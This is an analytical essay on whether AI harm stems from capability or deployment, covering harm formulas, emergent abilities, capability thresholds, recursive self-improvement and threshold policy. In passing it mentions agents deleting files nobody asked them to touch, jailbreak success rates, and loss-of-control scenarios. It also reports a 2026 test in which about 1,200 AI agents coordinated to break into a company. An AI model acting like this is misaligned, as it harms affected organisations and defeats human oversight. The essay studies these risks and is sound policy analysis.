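# Whether the danger from an AI system comes from its capability or from its deployment

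## The question and a simple model of harm

AI systems can hurt people in different ways. A criminal can use one to break into a company's network, a chatbot can give a sick person bad advice, and an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) can delete files nobody told it to touch. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about where the danger comes from. One view is that a system is dangerous once it can do certain things, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon, no matter who has it. Another is that the danger depends on how people use the system: who they are, how many of them there are, which tools they connect it to, and what protects the people it could hurt.

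Regulators who think the danger comes from a model's capability will want to test models before anyone uses them, and may hold back a model that has never harmed anyone. Those who think it comes from deployment will focus instead on the hospitals, banks and offices that use the model.

Both claims appear in the literature. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, holds that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier" and need stricter controls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped prepare, states that the social impact of a given level of capability "also depends" on how and where people deploy systems and on how others respond. This adds to the capability claim without rejecting it.

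The split is partly between two professions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes it from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. Engineers in that tradition study a product in the setting where it will be used. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. If the same robot is used in a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, so the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. McDermid and colleagues call this approach downstream safety. They use "upstream safety" for the way developers assess the most advanced general-purpose models, which treats risk as an aspect of capability and mostly leaves out the context.

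A decent reason for leaving out context is that a general-purpose model has no single one. Engineers have a similar problem. Some of their standards allow a component to be analysed apart from its use, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard even for an electric car motor, because a carmaker may put one on an axle or one at each wheel, and someone has to analyse every arrangement. A chatbot can be deployed in many more ways than a motor can be installed.

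### The terms, with one example

A small company might use an AI assistant to pay its bills. The assistant's *capability* is what it can do when given a task under stated test conditions. It can read an invoice, match it to an order and fill in a bank transfer, which the vendor knows because its engineers tried it on a few hundred test invoices. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do. It can pay an invoice that nobody has approved, but it may usually stop and ask.

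The login to the company's bank account is an *affordance*, meaning a resource or opportunity that people have given the system to affect the world. *Deployment* covers the conditions in which the assistant runs: one bookkeeper, forty invoices a week, a $5,000 limit on each payment and a human signature for anything larger. The limit and the signature are safeguards. *Exposure* is the contact between the running assistant and whatever it could harm, which here includes the suppliers, the bank and the company's savings.

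*Release* means making the assistant available to people outside the vendor's firm. It is only one form of deployment, since the vendor's accounts department may already have been using the assistant to pay real bills for months. Many writers treat the two as the same. Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting a system into operational use, "making it available to users in real-world settings", which fits a product launch better than it fits a developer's back office. The difference matters in law. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the European Union's AI Act arguably covers systems that a company runs only internally.

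The hardest boundary to draw is the one between capability and affordance. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), a paper from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, splits capability into several layers. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining further affordances from its current situation. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but no contextual capabilities. Similarly, a model that knows how to browse the web can't do so without an internet connection. In the paper's example of a reachable capability, GPT-4 fails at adding six-digit numbers but can still get the right sum if it can browse to an online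 calculator.

A good part of the disagreement depends on what counts as capability. Someone who says that danger comes from capability, and means contextual capability, has already included the internet connection, which an opponent would count as deployment. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists executing code as a capability, while Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, treat the opportunity to run code as an affordance and the authorisation to do so as a permission. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether its capability makes it dangerous. The solution is to state which tools and conditions the capability test included, and to count anything people add afterwards as deployment.

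### Sources of risk, risks and harms

Debates about AI danger also mix up things that could cause harm, the chance that they will, and harm that has already happened. Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition of risk from safety engineering, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In its example, a language model that produces text biased against some groups is a hazard, and the risk rating of "critical" is based on how likely and how severe the resulting injuries would be. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reserves the word "incident" for events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm.

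At the bill-paying company, an assistant that accepts a supposedly new account number for a supplier without checking it is a hazard. A one-in-fifty chance of losing $20,000 that way this year is a risk. The loss of $20,000 to a fraudster last Tuesday is a realised harm.

The distinction matters because the two sides tend to cite different kinds of evidence. Capability tests find possible sources of harm, while incident records count harms that have already happened. Neither measures risk, because a test doesn't give the probability that anyone will be hurt, and a clean record may only mean that few people have used the system yet. McDermid and colleagues are stricter about capabilities, because in their tradition nobody can assess the risk or benefit until the application is known. They point out that a model able to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, an ability Google DeepMind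 lists among its risk areas, might produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer.

### The formula

A short formula has room for both claims. Let H be the expected harm per year, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Then

H = N × a × s × L

where N is the number of users or running agents, a is the number of opportunities for harm that each of them creates in a year, s is the chance that one opportunity ends in harm, and L is the loss when it does. The first three factors multiply to the expected number of harmful events, and L turns events into losses. If 1,000 companies use the bill-paying assistant for 2,000 invoices each, and one invoice in a million goes to a fraudster at a cost of $20,000, the formula gives two events and $40,000 a year.

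Deployment sets N and a, which can be very large. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Capability affects s and L. A system that gives an attacker better help makes the attack more likely to succeed, which raises s. A system that can carry out a whole operation may do more damage in one go than one that can only draft an email, which raises L. Capability can also lower s, since a better assistant makes fewer mistakes with the invoices. Safeguards lower s, and so do defences outside the system, such as a bank's fraud checks.

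The quantity s is a product of several probabilities, and people often mistake one of them for the whole. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, or fewer, while tests of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse) show success rates in the tens of percent. They conclude that whether this gap is as bad as it looks depends on the context of use. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a jailbreak works 20% of the time, one answer in a hundred is good enough to make a difference, one person in a thousand who gets such an answer acts on it, and outside defences stop half of those attempts. Multiplying these gives an s of one in a million. A more capable model would raise the one in a hundred, a better filter would lower the 20%, and a more determined group of users would raise the one in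 a thousand.

The factors don't divide cleanly between capability and deployment. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that the military uses only to scan and transcribe archive documents with one that it uses for targeting. They argue that a malfunction needn't be any more likely in the targeting system, but its consequences would probably be worse. Moving a system from the archive to targeting is therefore a deployment decision that raises L without changing capability, and perhaps without changing N or a. Capability also affects deployment, because people find more uses for a system that works well.

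The formula is therefore best treated as a way to keep track of assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same limited claim for its own scheme, which treats capability, autonomy and external access as separate variables and gives no numerical estimates for extinction. Risk modellers have published far more detailed models, but four factors are enough to show where the two claims conflict.

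### Equal expected harm, different dangers

One imaginary system, System A, is a mass-market product that rarely does damage, and the damage is minor when it does. A second, System B, is a powerful tool with few users.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 100 million | 100 |
| Opportunities per user per year (a) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of harm per opportunity (s) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
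| Expected harmful events per year | 100 | 1 |
| Loss per event (L) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm per year (H) | $100 million | $100 million |

Systems A and B have the same expected harm. Each use of System A is almost perfectly safe, and the harm comes from a billion uses, so people who think the danger comes from deployment can cite it as an example. People who think the danger comes from capability can cite System B, which has only a hundred users.

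The yearly losses from the two systems would vary by very different amounts, though. If the opportunities are independent, the number of harmful events follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of rare events that occur at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so System A averages 100 events a year with a standard deviation of 10, and its losses fall between about $80 million and $120 million in roughly 95% of years. System B has no events in 37% of years, one event in another 37%, and two or more in the remaining 26%, when losses are at least $200 million. The standard deviation of the yearly loss is the square root of H × L, so if each event is a hundred times larger and the expected harm stays the same, the standard deviation is ten times larger.

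The spread matters a great deal to anyone who can't recover from a bad year, though it might not matter to a very large insurer, because good and bad years average out. For example, a compensation fund might be able to pay up to $150 million in a year and collapse if claims go higher. Although the expected claims are identical for both systems, System A would break the fund about one year in a million, and System B about one year in four.

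If System B's loss rises further, to $100 billion per event, and its chance of harm falls to one in a million per opportunity, expected harm is still $100 million a year. But on average, 999 years in a thousand pass with no event, and the remaining one brings a catastrophe. With System A, an operator sees about two harmful events a week, can work out what went wrong and can reduce s. With this version of System B, the first event may also be the first evidence that anything was wrong, and one would expect a long record without events before it.

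A dollar figure also doesn't show whether anyone can repair the damage. Stix and colleagues rank scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and separately by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The mildest scenarios are simple and inexpensive to stop, while the most extreme, such as human extinction, leave society no way to recover. The averaging argument fails for such losses because it depends on there being later years to average over. Someone who fears irreversible loss can therefore accept every number in the table and still want much tighter limits on System B, or at least on its stretched version.

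Someone who cares only about expected harm can reasonably reply that System A will almost certainly hurt people every year, and that a regulator who thinks only about catastrophes is choosing to leave those people unprotected. System A's harm also looks steady partly because the model assumes independence. All 100 million people use the same system, so one faulty update could raise s for all of them on the same day. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure, and McDermid and colleagues count it among the main things to look for in a complex system.

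### Three questions inside "depends on"

People who argue about whether danger "depends on" capability or deployment are often answering different questions. One is what causes the harm. Because the formula is a product, H is zero whenever any factor is zero. The chatbot in cold storage harms nobody, however able it is, because it has no users. A system that can't do anything harmful has an s of zero, so it causes no harm even with a billion users. Harm therefore requires both capability and deployment, and asking what share of it each one causes is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Some critics go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all. The effect of changing one factor also depends on the others. For example, doubling s adds a million times as many harmful events when a hundred million people use the system as when a hundred do.

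A *change* in harm, unlike harm itself, can sensibly be divided into shares. Suppose that in one year the number of users grows tenfold and a more capable model doubles s, so harm grows twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the growth in users accounts for about 77% of the rise and capability for 23%. If the number of users then levels off and the next model raises s tenfold, capability accounts for all of that year's rise. "It's mostly deployment" can therefore be true of one year and false of the next, even though the causes of harm, in the sense of the previous paragraph, haven't changed.

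A good trigger for precautions must be observable early enough to act on, but it needn't be the largest contributor to harm. Capability has an advantage as a trigger because developers can test for it before a system has any outside users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) explains that assessors ask whether a risk crosses a threshold that demands action, but often define that threshold by a measure of capability, such as the result of a model evaluation.

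*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which sets its "High" threshold at capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the formula, this definition sets a very large L, implies something about s, and leaves out N. Neither System A nor System B in the table approaches that level of damage, although each costs $100 million a year. The evaluation gives the framework only 10% for stating its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities, so even what the definition implies about s is vague.

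Regulators face the same choice when deciding what should trigger a rule, and both options have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compares rules on uses of AI with rules on models. Rules on uses can also burden model developers heavily, because compliance costs deter customers. Rules on models are poorly targeted, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware.

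The answers to these questions can differ within a single work. Stix and colleagues recommend precautions on the deployment side, where policymakers would limit the settings in which AI systems run, the affordances they have and the permissions people give them. Yet they don't think capability is a minor cause. They call a framework built on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal", but set it aside because researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

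## Whether danger starts at a threshold or grows before it

Developers make AI models more capable largely by scaling them, which means training them with more computation and data. A common claim is that scaling is dangerous whether or not the resulting model crosses a threshold. Those who disagree would wait for the threshold before treating scaling as dangerous, because they think a model that can't quite do something terrible is no more dangerous than one that can't come close. In the formula H = N × a × s × L, the two sides disagree about how s and L change with capability when the users and their opportunities stay the same.

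"Threshold" can mean a line that people draw, such as the capability thresholds in company policies. It can also mean a sudden rise in harm, more clearly called a "step", that would exist even if nobody had drawn a line. A company can put its line anywhere, so the line is not evidence of how harm grows.

### Three shapes for harm

Suppose a test scores every model from 0 to 100, and one kind of harm can cost up to about $100 million a year. Here are three invented ways the yearly cost, in millions of dollars, could rise with the score.

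| Score | Steady growth | S-curve | Step at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 98 | 100 |

With steady growth, ten more points always add $10 million, so scaling is dangerous at every level. On the S-curve, the ten points below 60 add $38 million, while ten points near the bottom or the top add very little. With a step, going from 20 to 59 adds nothing, and the next point adds $100 million.

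How danger changes with capability probably depends on the kind of harm. If scam emails become slightly more persuasive, criminals probably collect slightly more money, so the harm grows fairly steadily. If a bank's software rejects every forged document below a fixed quality, the harm from forgery would jump once an AI system could reach that quality. The danger from accidents, such as the bill-paying assistant's mistakes, may even fall as capability increases.

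It's also hard to tell steady growth from an S-curve early on. Going from 40 to 50 points adds about $10 million in both cases, but going from 50 to 60 adds nearly four times as much on the S-curve.

### How smooth progress can look like a step

Smooth underlying progress can produce an S-curve. If a task has 32 independent stages that must all succeed, a system that gets each stage right with probability p completes the task with probability p³².

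| Reliability per stage | Success on the whole task | Success with one retry per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 19.4% | 92% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 99.7% |

The largest proportional change in the overall success rate comes first. Going from 80% to 90% per stage multiplies it by 43, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by less than four. If ten thousand people attempt the task, the early improvement raises the number of successes from about 8 to about 343, but a test with a few dozen attempts might still show zero or one. Someone who only sees the middle column might conclude that the system couldn't do the task at all and then suddenly could.

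*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to derive how long a task can be before success falls to a given rate. For a success rate of one half, the length is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the reliability of each stage. This is 69 stages at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The last column of the table assumes that the system detects every failed stage and can retry it once, with the same chance of success. This helps far more than repeating the whole task. Attempting the whole task twice would raise the 80% system's chance of at least one success from 0.08% to 0.16%, whereas one retry per stage raises it to 27%. If the system detects only half of its failures, that chance falls to 1.7%. Some failures also can't be retried, because they set off an alarm or destroy the materials.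 Error correction therefore makes the apparent step occur at a lower level of reliability, and how much lower depends on whether the system can check its work.

*Odysseys* (2026), a test of web agents, shows how much the limit on an agent's actions can matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of long tasks when it could take 100 actions and 76.5% when it could take 200. Even if every run that hit the 200-action limit had eventually succeeded, the rate would still have been only 86%. In one task about clinical trials, the agent got zero on all seven criteria. It opened several of the right pages, switched to fetching the data with a program, and never filled in the document it was supposed to produce.

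That failure doesn't look like 32 independent coin flips. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model but not a confirmed law. Its alternative is that runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

The evidence that failures are independent has also weakened. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. In later fits, the failure rate fell as a task went on, and Ord dropped the constant-rate hypothesis in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports one such fit, with a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, where 1 would mean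 a constant rate. At 0.6, doubling the length of a task reduces a 50% chance of success to 35% rather than 25%.

According to the same paper, a set of different tasks can't establish this. Suppose agents have a 1% chance of failing each minute on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. After half an hour, they have failed most of the hard tasks and nearly all the tasks still running are easy, so the average failure rate drops from 5.5% to about 1.5% a minute, although it hasn't changed on any single task. Repeating the same task many times would distinguish between the two explanations.

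Either explanation, though, makes the average curve across tasks flatter than the independent model predicts. A system whose 50% mark is at one hour would complete a five-hour task 3% of the time with a constant failure rate, but about 16% of the time with a shape parameter of 0.6. This matters for the argument about danger because the system would succeed more often than the independent model predicts well before it looks competent, and fail more often after it does.

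### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued at length about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lack and larger ones have. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a definition in which a model performs at chance level on a task until it reaches a certain scale, and well above chance after that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among its examples.

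Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose the 32-stage task is to produce a 32-digit answer, and only a perfect answer counts. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 99%, its score rises from almost nothing to 72.5%. A score that gave credit for each digit would rise smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found mostly smooth curves with continuous measures, but acknowledged that some real discontinuities could exist.

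Later work has found some abrupt changes that remain under continuous scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts results from Du and colleagues, who plotted performance against a model's error in predicting its training text instead of against its size. On certain tasks, ability appeared only once that error fell below a particular level, and this threshold remained when they used continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures in small models.

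Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed of these results in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random starting point, and looked for when each run learned a simple task such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. The probability that a model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply. The timing of this rise varied at random between runs. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did.

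Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause of the jump, which came when the model's attention heads learned a pattern that the task needs. These heads determine which earlier words the model uses. When the researchers copied the learned patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump, it could do most of the task. This is good evidence that the jump happened inside the model and not just in the scoring, although their largest model had only 410 million parameters and the tasks were very simple.

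*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, since Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a chart can show a jump without a sudden change in the model, and the later studies showed that some jumps do reflect such a change.

Both sides of this dispute were arguing about models, but the right way to score harm depends on what an attack requires. If an attack needs all 32 stages, all-or-nothing scoring is correct, and the steep rise is a real increase in danger to the victims. The smooth score is still useful as a warning, because an evaluator who measures reliability at each stage can see the rise coming. One who only checks whether the whole attack works may see nothing until it does.

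How much warning to expect is an open question. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict the moment of emergence in its test runs, but not in the most advanced models. Developers train only one model of that kind at a time, and for most capabilities of concern nobody knows of an earlier sign to watch for. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are. In one of their examples, a model became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted it to work step by step, so a jump can also come from using the same model differently.

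### Why an unknown step is a slope

Each run in the experiment with ten training runs had a sharp step, but a developer about to train a new model of a given size would know only that larger models are more likely to learn the task. The developer's risk therefore rises gradually with size, even though no individual model improves gradually.

Expected harm also grows gradually when there is a single threshold and nobody knows where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between scores of 40 and 80. A system at 50 then has a 25% chance of being past it, and one at 60 has a 50% chance. If passing the threshold causes $100 billion of harm, each point of capability between 40 and 80 adds 2.5 percentage points of probability and $2.5 billion of expected harm. A company that plans to act at 60 because it is the middle of the range accepts a 50% chance of being too late. To keep that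 chance at 5%, it would have to act at 42.

One could object that this slope exists only in people's beliefs. If the step is at 70, systems at 45 and 60 both hurt no one. The argument therefore shows that a decision-maker who doesn't know where the step is should give something up to avoid the last few points before it, not that harm itself rises before the step.

The slope also depends heavily on the assumed range. If the step could lie anywhere between 40 and 200, a system at 50 has a 6% chance of being past it, and if the range starts at 70, the chance is zero. People can produce a slope for any danger by naming a wide enough range, so they need evidence that the range should include systems like the one in question.

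Experience can also change the slope. Suppose a system at 60 has been running for a year, and a step below 60 would certainly have been noticed by now. The step must then lie between 60 and 80, and the next point carries a 5% chance of crossing it instead of 2.5%. If the system reaches 70 without crossing it, the chance for the next point is 10%. A good safety record thus clears the current system but makes each further increase more dangerous than the last. If the harm is rare or slow to appear, however, a quiet year is much weaker evidence, and part of the original 50% chance that the step lies below 60 remains.

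Better tests can narrow the range more directly. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes companies' thresholds as educated guesses that they refine over time. He proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. In one example, someone without training would have to complete a harmless project, about as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon, with only the model's guidance. Such a test is expensive, but failing it would be much better evidence than a poor quiz score that the model has not reached the threshold.

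### AI that speeds up AI research

Karnofsky lists six capabilities that might deserve a tripwire. The strongest candidate for a real threshold is the ability to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If better AI produces better AI, a small improvement could set off a long series of further ones.

In a simple model, each unit of progress yields r further units, each of which yields r more, and so on. Total progress is 1 + r + r² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. This threshold comes from the mathematics, so changing the metric does not remove it.

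However, the amplification starts long before r reaches 1. It also becomes very sensitive to small errors in r as r approaches 1, since going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Crossing the threshold changes little at first. After ten further rounds, total progress is about 10.5 units at r = 0.99 and 11.6 at r = 1.01. After 200 rounds, the totals are about 87 and 639.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how close the real loop is to its threshold. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

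- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- The second number is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
- The third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They put it at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

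The second number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the productivity benefit may have been close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, even using the fourfold figure, which they think is too high. They also think the gain per point has been increasing.

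At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. Using this as a rough value for r in the simple model gives a total of 2.3, so feedback would already more than double the effect of an improvement while r was still well below the threshold. In a 2026 research note from METR, which measures AI capabilities, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

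### The case for a sharp transition

The idea of a sharp transition goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion might not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as the machines improve.

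Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the machines could win this race. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that the leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but once AI systems match human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions. Those systems would then make their successors cheaper and better, which would enlarge the workforce again.

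On diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the return to research in three areas of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and after full automation, progress would accelerate at any value above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the values stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

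These values differ from the r in 1/(1 − r), but they correspond closely to the first of Cunningham's three numbers, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. If that number is 1.2 instead, the required gain per ECI point falls from 15% to about 13%. At 1.9 it falls to about 8%, which is less than the 9% they derived from the survey. The survey figure is probably inflated, so this doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed. But the position of even the best-studied threshold in the debate is uncertain, and the argument about unknown steps applies to it too.

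Chan and colleagues acknowledge several possible obstacles to an explosion in AI progress. Testing ideas takes computing power, and if experiments must grow along with the models, the limited data suggest that software progress alone couldn't cause one. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might speed up only part of the work. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, after which progress depends on whatever the AI can't improve. They also say that rapid progress in the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms wouldn't necessarily make a system better at other things, such as biology.

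A further limit on how sharp the transition could be comes from Ord (2026), who shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't go to infinity in a finite time unless the time needed to build each new generation shrinks towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without going to infinity in a finite time. But progress can be too fast without being infinite. Ord points out that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. Danger would still grow gradually with capability, but the intermediate stages would be brief.

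In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) places the threshold at the point where a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, equals 1. Above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. The number is χ × a / σ, where a (not the a in the harm formula) is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the company's development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

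This definition doesn't set a level of capability. The fraction χ depends on whether people can review, test and integrate what the AI produces, so two companies with identical models can be on opposite sides of the threshold. They can also push each other over it. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements leaking from each to the other add 0.4. Their combined number is 1.1, so together they are self-amplifying even though neither is alone. The strongest example of a capability threshold therefore depends partly on how developers deploy their own systems internally.

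### Which versions of the claim hold

Not every increase in capability adds danger. A system with 60% reliability per stage completes the 32-stage task about once in 12 million attempts, and raising that to 65% would make no practical difference to a hundred users. Some thresholds are also real, and an increase that stays below one may do no harm.

If a system's capability is in the range where a danger threshold might plausibly lie, scaling it further raises expected harm even if it turns out not to cross the threshold, because nobody can know that beforehand. The size of the increase depends on the evidence for the range, and scaling a system far below the range may not raise expected harm at all.

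Danger begins before the threshold even in AI research, where the threshold is most clearly real. A loop with r = 0.9 is below the threshold but still multiplies progress by ten. Chan and colleagues think AI research hasn't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they also describe a July 2026 test in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

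## What capability thresholds do in company policy and law

Companies and governments set capability thresholds, even though danger often grows before a threshold is reached, for much the same reason that legislators set drink-driving limits. Each drink makes a crash somewhat more likely, and nothing special happens to a driver at 0.08% blood alcohol. Legislators still picked a number because a police officer can check it at the roadside, and a driver who is over it can't use feeling fine as a defence.

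A yes-or-no decision can also create a threshold when danger grows steadily with capability. In the steady-growth example, each point of capability adds $1 million of harm a year. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $30 million a year and halves the harm. The safeguards prevent $20 million of harm a year at a score of 40, $30 million at 60 and $40 million at 80. A company weighing costs against harm should therefore switch them on at 60, even though a system at 61 is hardly more dangerous than one at 59.

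If the company instead repeated this calculation for every new model, the people estimating the harm would have a strong incentive to arrive at $55 million, because the company would already have spent a great deal of money on the finished model and would want to sell it. A threshold set the year before is harder to dispute, because nobody knew then which model it would delay. That advantage disappears if the company can change the threshold when a model gets close to it, or if it never decided what it would do once a model crossed it.

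### Compute, capability and risk

Anyone setting a threshold also has to choose what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three options. The simplest is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. Developers can forecast this amount early and measure it easily, but it's a poor guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

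A capability threshold requires testing what the model can do. This testing takes more work, but it provides more information about the risk and is still easier than estimating the risk itself.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

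Training computation is not one of the four factors in the formula H = N × a × s × L, though it tends to rise with capability. A capability test covers part of s and L. Only a risk threshold covers all four factors, including the number of users. It can also distinguish between the two imaginary systems from the first section, because Koessler and colleagues allow a threshold to combine several pairs of likelihood and severity. A limit of $150 million on expected yearly harm would allow both systems. A second limit, allowing at most a 5% chance of losing $200 million or more in a year, would stop only System B, whose chance is 26%.

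This is why Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled. Their main objection to relying on them is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A company that must stay under a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. And someone has to decide how much harm the benefits justify, a decision they think regulators can make most legitimately. As a compromise, they propose that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

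A company can convert the risk it will accept into a capability threshold, as in this example with invented numbers. The company accepts at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year that its model helps somebody carry out a certain kind of attack. It expects 200 people a year to try and its safeguards to stop 99% of them, so two get through. The company stays within its limit as long as each of those two has less than about a one-in-2,000 chance of success. The threshold is the capability level at which the model would give them that chance.

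Then the product becomes popular and 2,000 people a year try. Twenty get through, and a model exactly at the threshold now carries a risk of about 1%, ten times the limit, although its capability hasn't changed. The company should have lowered the threshold or improved the safeguards. Every capability threshold depends on a forecast of deployment, including how many people will try, even if nobody has written it down.

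*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, takes a stricter position on risk thresholds. It argues that a company with no stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders then have nothing to examine. The paper says each measurable warning sign, such as a test score, should have a matching measurable standard for the safeguards and an argument that meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. It says a company that can't meet the standard should pause. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, would let risk thresholds inform such decisions but not settle them, at least until the estimates improve.

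### OpenAI's cyber levels and the Astra decision

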